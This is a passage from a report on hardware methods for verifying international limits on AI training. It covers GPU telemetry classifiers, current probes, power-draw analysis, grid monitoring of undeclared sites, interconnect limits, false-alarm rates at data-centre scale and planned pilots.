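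The finished classifier was 98.2% accurate. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. It also worked on chip models it had not been trained on, with at least 99.4% accuracy on undisguised work.

The researchers acted as both evader and detector for five rounds and produced 20 families of disguise. They tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. Its accuracy on an unfamiliar family averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises by someone who had studied the classifier. It caught 43% to 87% of those disguises. When several chips trained together, it caught at least 99.6%. That is encouraging because nobody can train a frontier model on one chip, but the largest group had only eight chips.

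All these results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a chip's owner can reset, forge or suppress them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that tamper-resistant mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

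Monfared and colleagues tested a way to check what a chip is doing without trusted readings. The verifier sends the chip puzzles and times its answers. A chip running a secret job answers late, and one whose memory is full of something else takes longer to fetch data. The researchers describe the results as rough indicators, not proofs. The puzzles also use electricity and take up chip time that the owner would rather sell.

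### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can instead bring its own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The 930 recordings in which no one tried to disguise the workload covered 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

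They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, and tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule raised that last figure to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote the rule after seeing how the disguise worked, which a real inspector might not be able to do. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much time or as many chips.

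Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip and only a few disguises. They add that a verifier would need physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site, which is a much bigger concession for a government than sending in routine readings.

### Checking a chip against its declaration

Training can take many forms, and a classifier may miss one that was not among its examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier first records the chip doing its owner's declared work, then flags anything that looks different.

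Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip running a small language model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was answering requests for only 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours and idle for the rest, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on a busy chip.

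The weak point is the first recording, called the reference. In one trial, Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, and the monitor then raised its alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice that mistake immediately. In another trial, Kimpson used idle time to set the alarm's threshold but not to train the monitor. That monitor missed all 188 episodes but raised no false alarms, so from outside it appeared to be working perfectly.

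A monitor that raises no alarm is therefore poor evidence that a state is complying. Kimpson advises inspectors to witness the reference recording, spread it over several days, and regularly test the monitor with training they know about. When the reference came from a single day, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor reacted as strongly to undeclared non-AI work as to training, so a laboratory would have to explain an undeclared physics calculation.

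### Electricity outside the chip

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested whether electricity readings can put a limit on how much secret work a data centre could be doing, since every calculation uses energy. On Nvidia A100s, an older chip, a single operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending on the data and how precisely the chip represented each number, so the same meter reading can fit very different amounts of work.

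The researchers expressed the secret work that a meter might miss as a share of the machine's full capacity for declared work. The worst case was 116%. The share can exceed 100% because chips do less precise arithmetic faster. A schedule they constructed hid at least 41%. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work and is granted several other concessions, the limit falls to 5.9%. If the ratio held for newer chips, that share of the capacity of 100,000 H100s could still perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about two days.

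The pattern of electricity use may reveal more than the total. When chips train a model together, they pause about once a second to exchange results, which gives their power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that looks for this rhythm in a whole building's power supply. When training was not concealed, the software detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. When training was concealed, it detected at least 87% of runs within a day and wrongly flagged about one in 1,000 days with no hidden training.

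These figures come from simulations, because companies don't publish measurements of whole data centres. The simulated training run also accounted for 90% of the computing equipment's peak power. A cheat who used 5% of a large site would be much harder to notice, and the test doesn't cover that case.

Electricity records might also help find undeclared sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. At that rate, the container of 100 chips that satellites would probably miss would draw about 160 kilowatts. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and BC Hydro in Canada cut electricity theft by over 80% by comparing readings along its lines with customers'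 meter readings.

Parshall analysed existing records rather than running a field trial. The number of buildings that would be wrongly suspected is very uncertain. The United States has about 492,000 commercial buildings that average over 50 kilowatts. In a sample of real meters, 0.8% of such buildings used power almost as steadily as an AI cluster, but in a national model only 0.002% did. Nationwide, that would mean either about 3,700 suspicious buildings or about eight. In harder cases, where the load is less visible, Parshall often estimates around 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as the American workplace safety agency carries out.

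A government could use this method to enforce its own law at home, but a foreign verifier would have to trust data from the other state's utilities. The method doesn't yet cover sites that generate their own power.

### Limits on the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart's proposal to let chips serve customers but not train together now has a small prototype. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) linked two servers, each with two A100s. They trained two language models and ran inference for text, images and video.

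Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes. The researchers therefore proposed a limit of one megabyte a second. One of their training runs exchanged 10 terabytes, which takes about 83 minutes at two gigabytes a second but nearly four months at the limit. The alarm also detected the one kind of disguised training they tried.

The margin was narrower for some legitimate work. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, and loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit, so inspectors would need a procedure for exceptions. The method may also fail to stop reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Most of the computing is inference, so it may need less traffic than other training.

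Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their version is trivial to fool because it is software running on the owner's machines. Amodo, a British hardware company, has built a prototype that limits traffic with separate network processors, which is closer to what two rival states would need.

### A design that nobody has built

The fingerprinting system from Cankaya and colleagues, which would hash all traffic into and out of a data centre, exists only as a design. It is intended for 100,000 chips or more. Their simulation of part of it handled 39 megabits a second, about 2,600 times slower than a single standard link at the edge of a data centre. They argue that existing equipment could handle the full speed, and they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

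The design also has a serious leak. Because reruns don't match exactly, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and an owner could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 40 megabits a second could escape this way from a site with 200,000 chips, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would stop most of the leak, and some developers have recently published software for this.

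### How false alarms become disputes

By April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's experiment now makes a rough calculation possible. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable on one chip. Across 100,000 chips it becomes:

100,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 270,000 false alarms a day

Suppose 100 of the chips are being used for secret training and each sets off one alarm that day. The table shows how many alarms would be genuine if engineers made the monitor more reliable.

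| False alarms per chip | False alarms a day | Share of all alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| One every 8.8 hours | 270,000 | 0.04% |
| One a month | 3,300 | 3% |
| One a year | 270 | 27% |
| One every ten years | 27 | 79% |

Even a monitor that makes one mistake per chip each year would be wrong roughly three times out of four. If each alarm took an inspector four hours to resolve, 270 alarms a day would require 135 inspectors for a single data centre. The OPCW has about 100 for the whole world. Each alarm could also start a dispute between two governments.

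The starting figure is uncertain because it is based on only one alarm. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from one alarm every two hours to one every two weeks.

A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips trigger alarms together, as they would in a large training run. This would remove most random false alarms. It would work less well against false alarms with a common cause, such as a software update that changes how every chip behaves at once. A single meter for the whole building would also produce far fewer false alarms than 100,000 probes, but it would miss smaller violations.

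### From one chip to 100,000

The largest of these hardware tests is still thousands of times smaller than a large data centre.

| Method | Stage | Chips in the largest test | How many times smaller than 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Built and tested | 8 | 12,500 |
| Limits on links (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | Built in software | 4 | 25,000 |
| Current probe that sorts work by type (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Built and tested | 1 | 100,000 |
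| Current probe that checks declarations (Kimpson) | Built and tested | 1 | 100,000 |
| Rhythm in a building's power use (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated | None | – |
| Search of electricity records (Parshall) | Calculated from existing data | None | – |
| Fingerprints of all traffic (Cankaya and colleagues) | Designed, with a partial simulation | None | – |

Some parts of verification get easier at scale, because the constant traffic between chips gives the verifier more to detect and a cheater has to disguise all the chips at once.

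Other parts of verification get harder at a large site. Kimpson's reference contained nearly an hour and a half of declared work from one chip running one small model. A large site runs many models under changing demand, and inspectors would have to witness recordings of every kind of work. They would also have to do this for every chip, unless further tests show that one chip's reference works for another. Each replacement for a failed chip might need a new reference too. Cankaya and colleagues cite data that imply one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or 48 a day among 100,000 chips.

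### What nobody has tested

These experiments leave several gaps that matter for a treaty:

- **A contest between governments.** In the tests described here, researchers designed both the disguises and the detectors. A state could employ hundreds of specialists, alter the chips themselves and keep its best method secret until it mattered.
- **Chips from other makers.** The detection tests used Nvidia chips, so the published accuracy figures may not apply to Huawei's or Google's.
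- **A working data centre.** Nobody has published a test with an outside meter on a site that trains a frontier model while serving real customers.
- **Several methods together.** Combining a current probe, a link limit and network taps should make cheating harder, but nobody has measured how often one disguise would defeat all three.
- **Long periods.** Kimpson's recordings of declared inference covered four days, while a treaty might last for years, with new software every few weeks.
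- **The response to an alarm.** No exercise has tested whether two governments could settle a disputed reading without revealing secrets or abandoning the agreement.

### Pilots and who pays for them

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots meant to close some of these gaps. Amodo is fitting network taps to a rack of H200s and rerunning some of the work to check it, much as Cankaya's low-trust system would. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers and invited a red team to try to defeat it. A government funds the red team, which controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. That makes it a better test than one in which the designers choose the attacks, although the attackers and defenders still aren't rival states.

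Amodo doesn't name that government or say who pays for its own pilot. The company builds this equipment and would profit if governments adopted it. It also supplied the H200 hardware for both current-probe studies, which makes them less independent of each other than studies from two separate laboratories would be. Much of the other work comes from small research programmes. Pivotal Research supported Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson worked within MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

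More public money may follow. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each, so each government could see how the other's instruments performed before relying on them. An AI version could start with one rack of chips in each country. The visiting side would choose the instruments, and the host would try to hide a training run from them.
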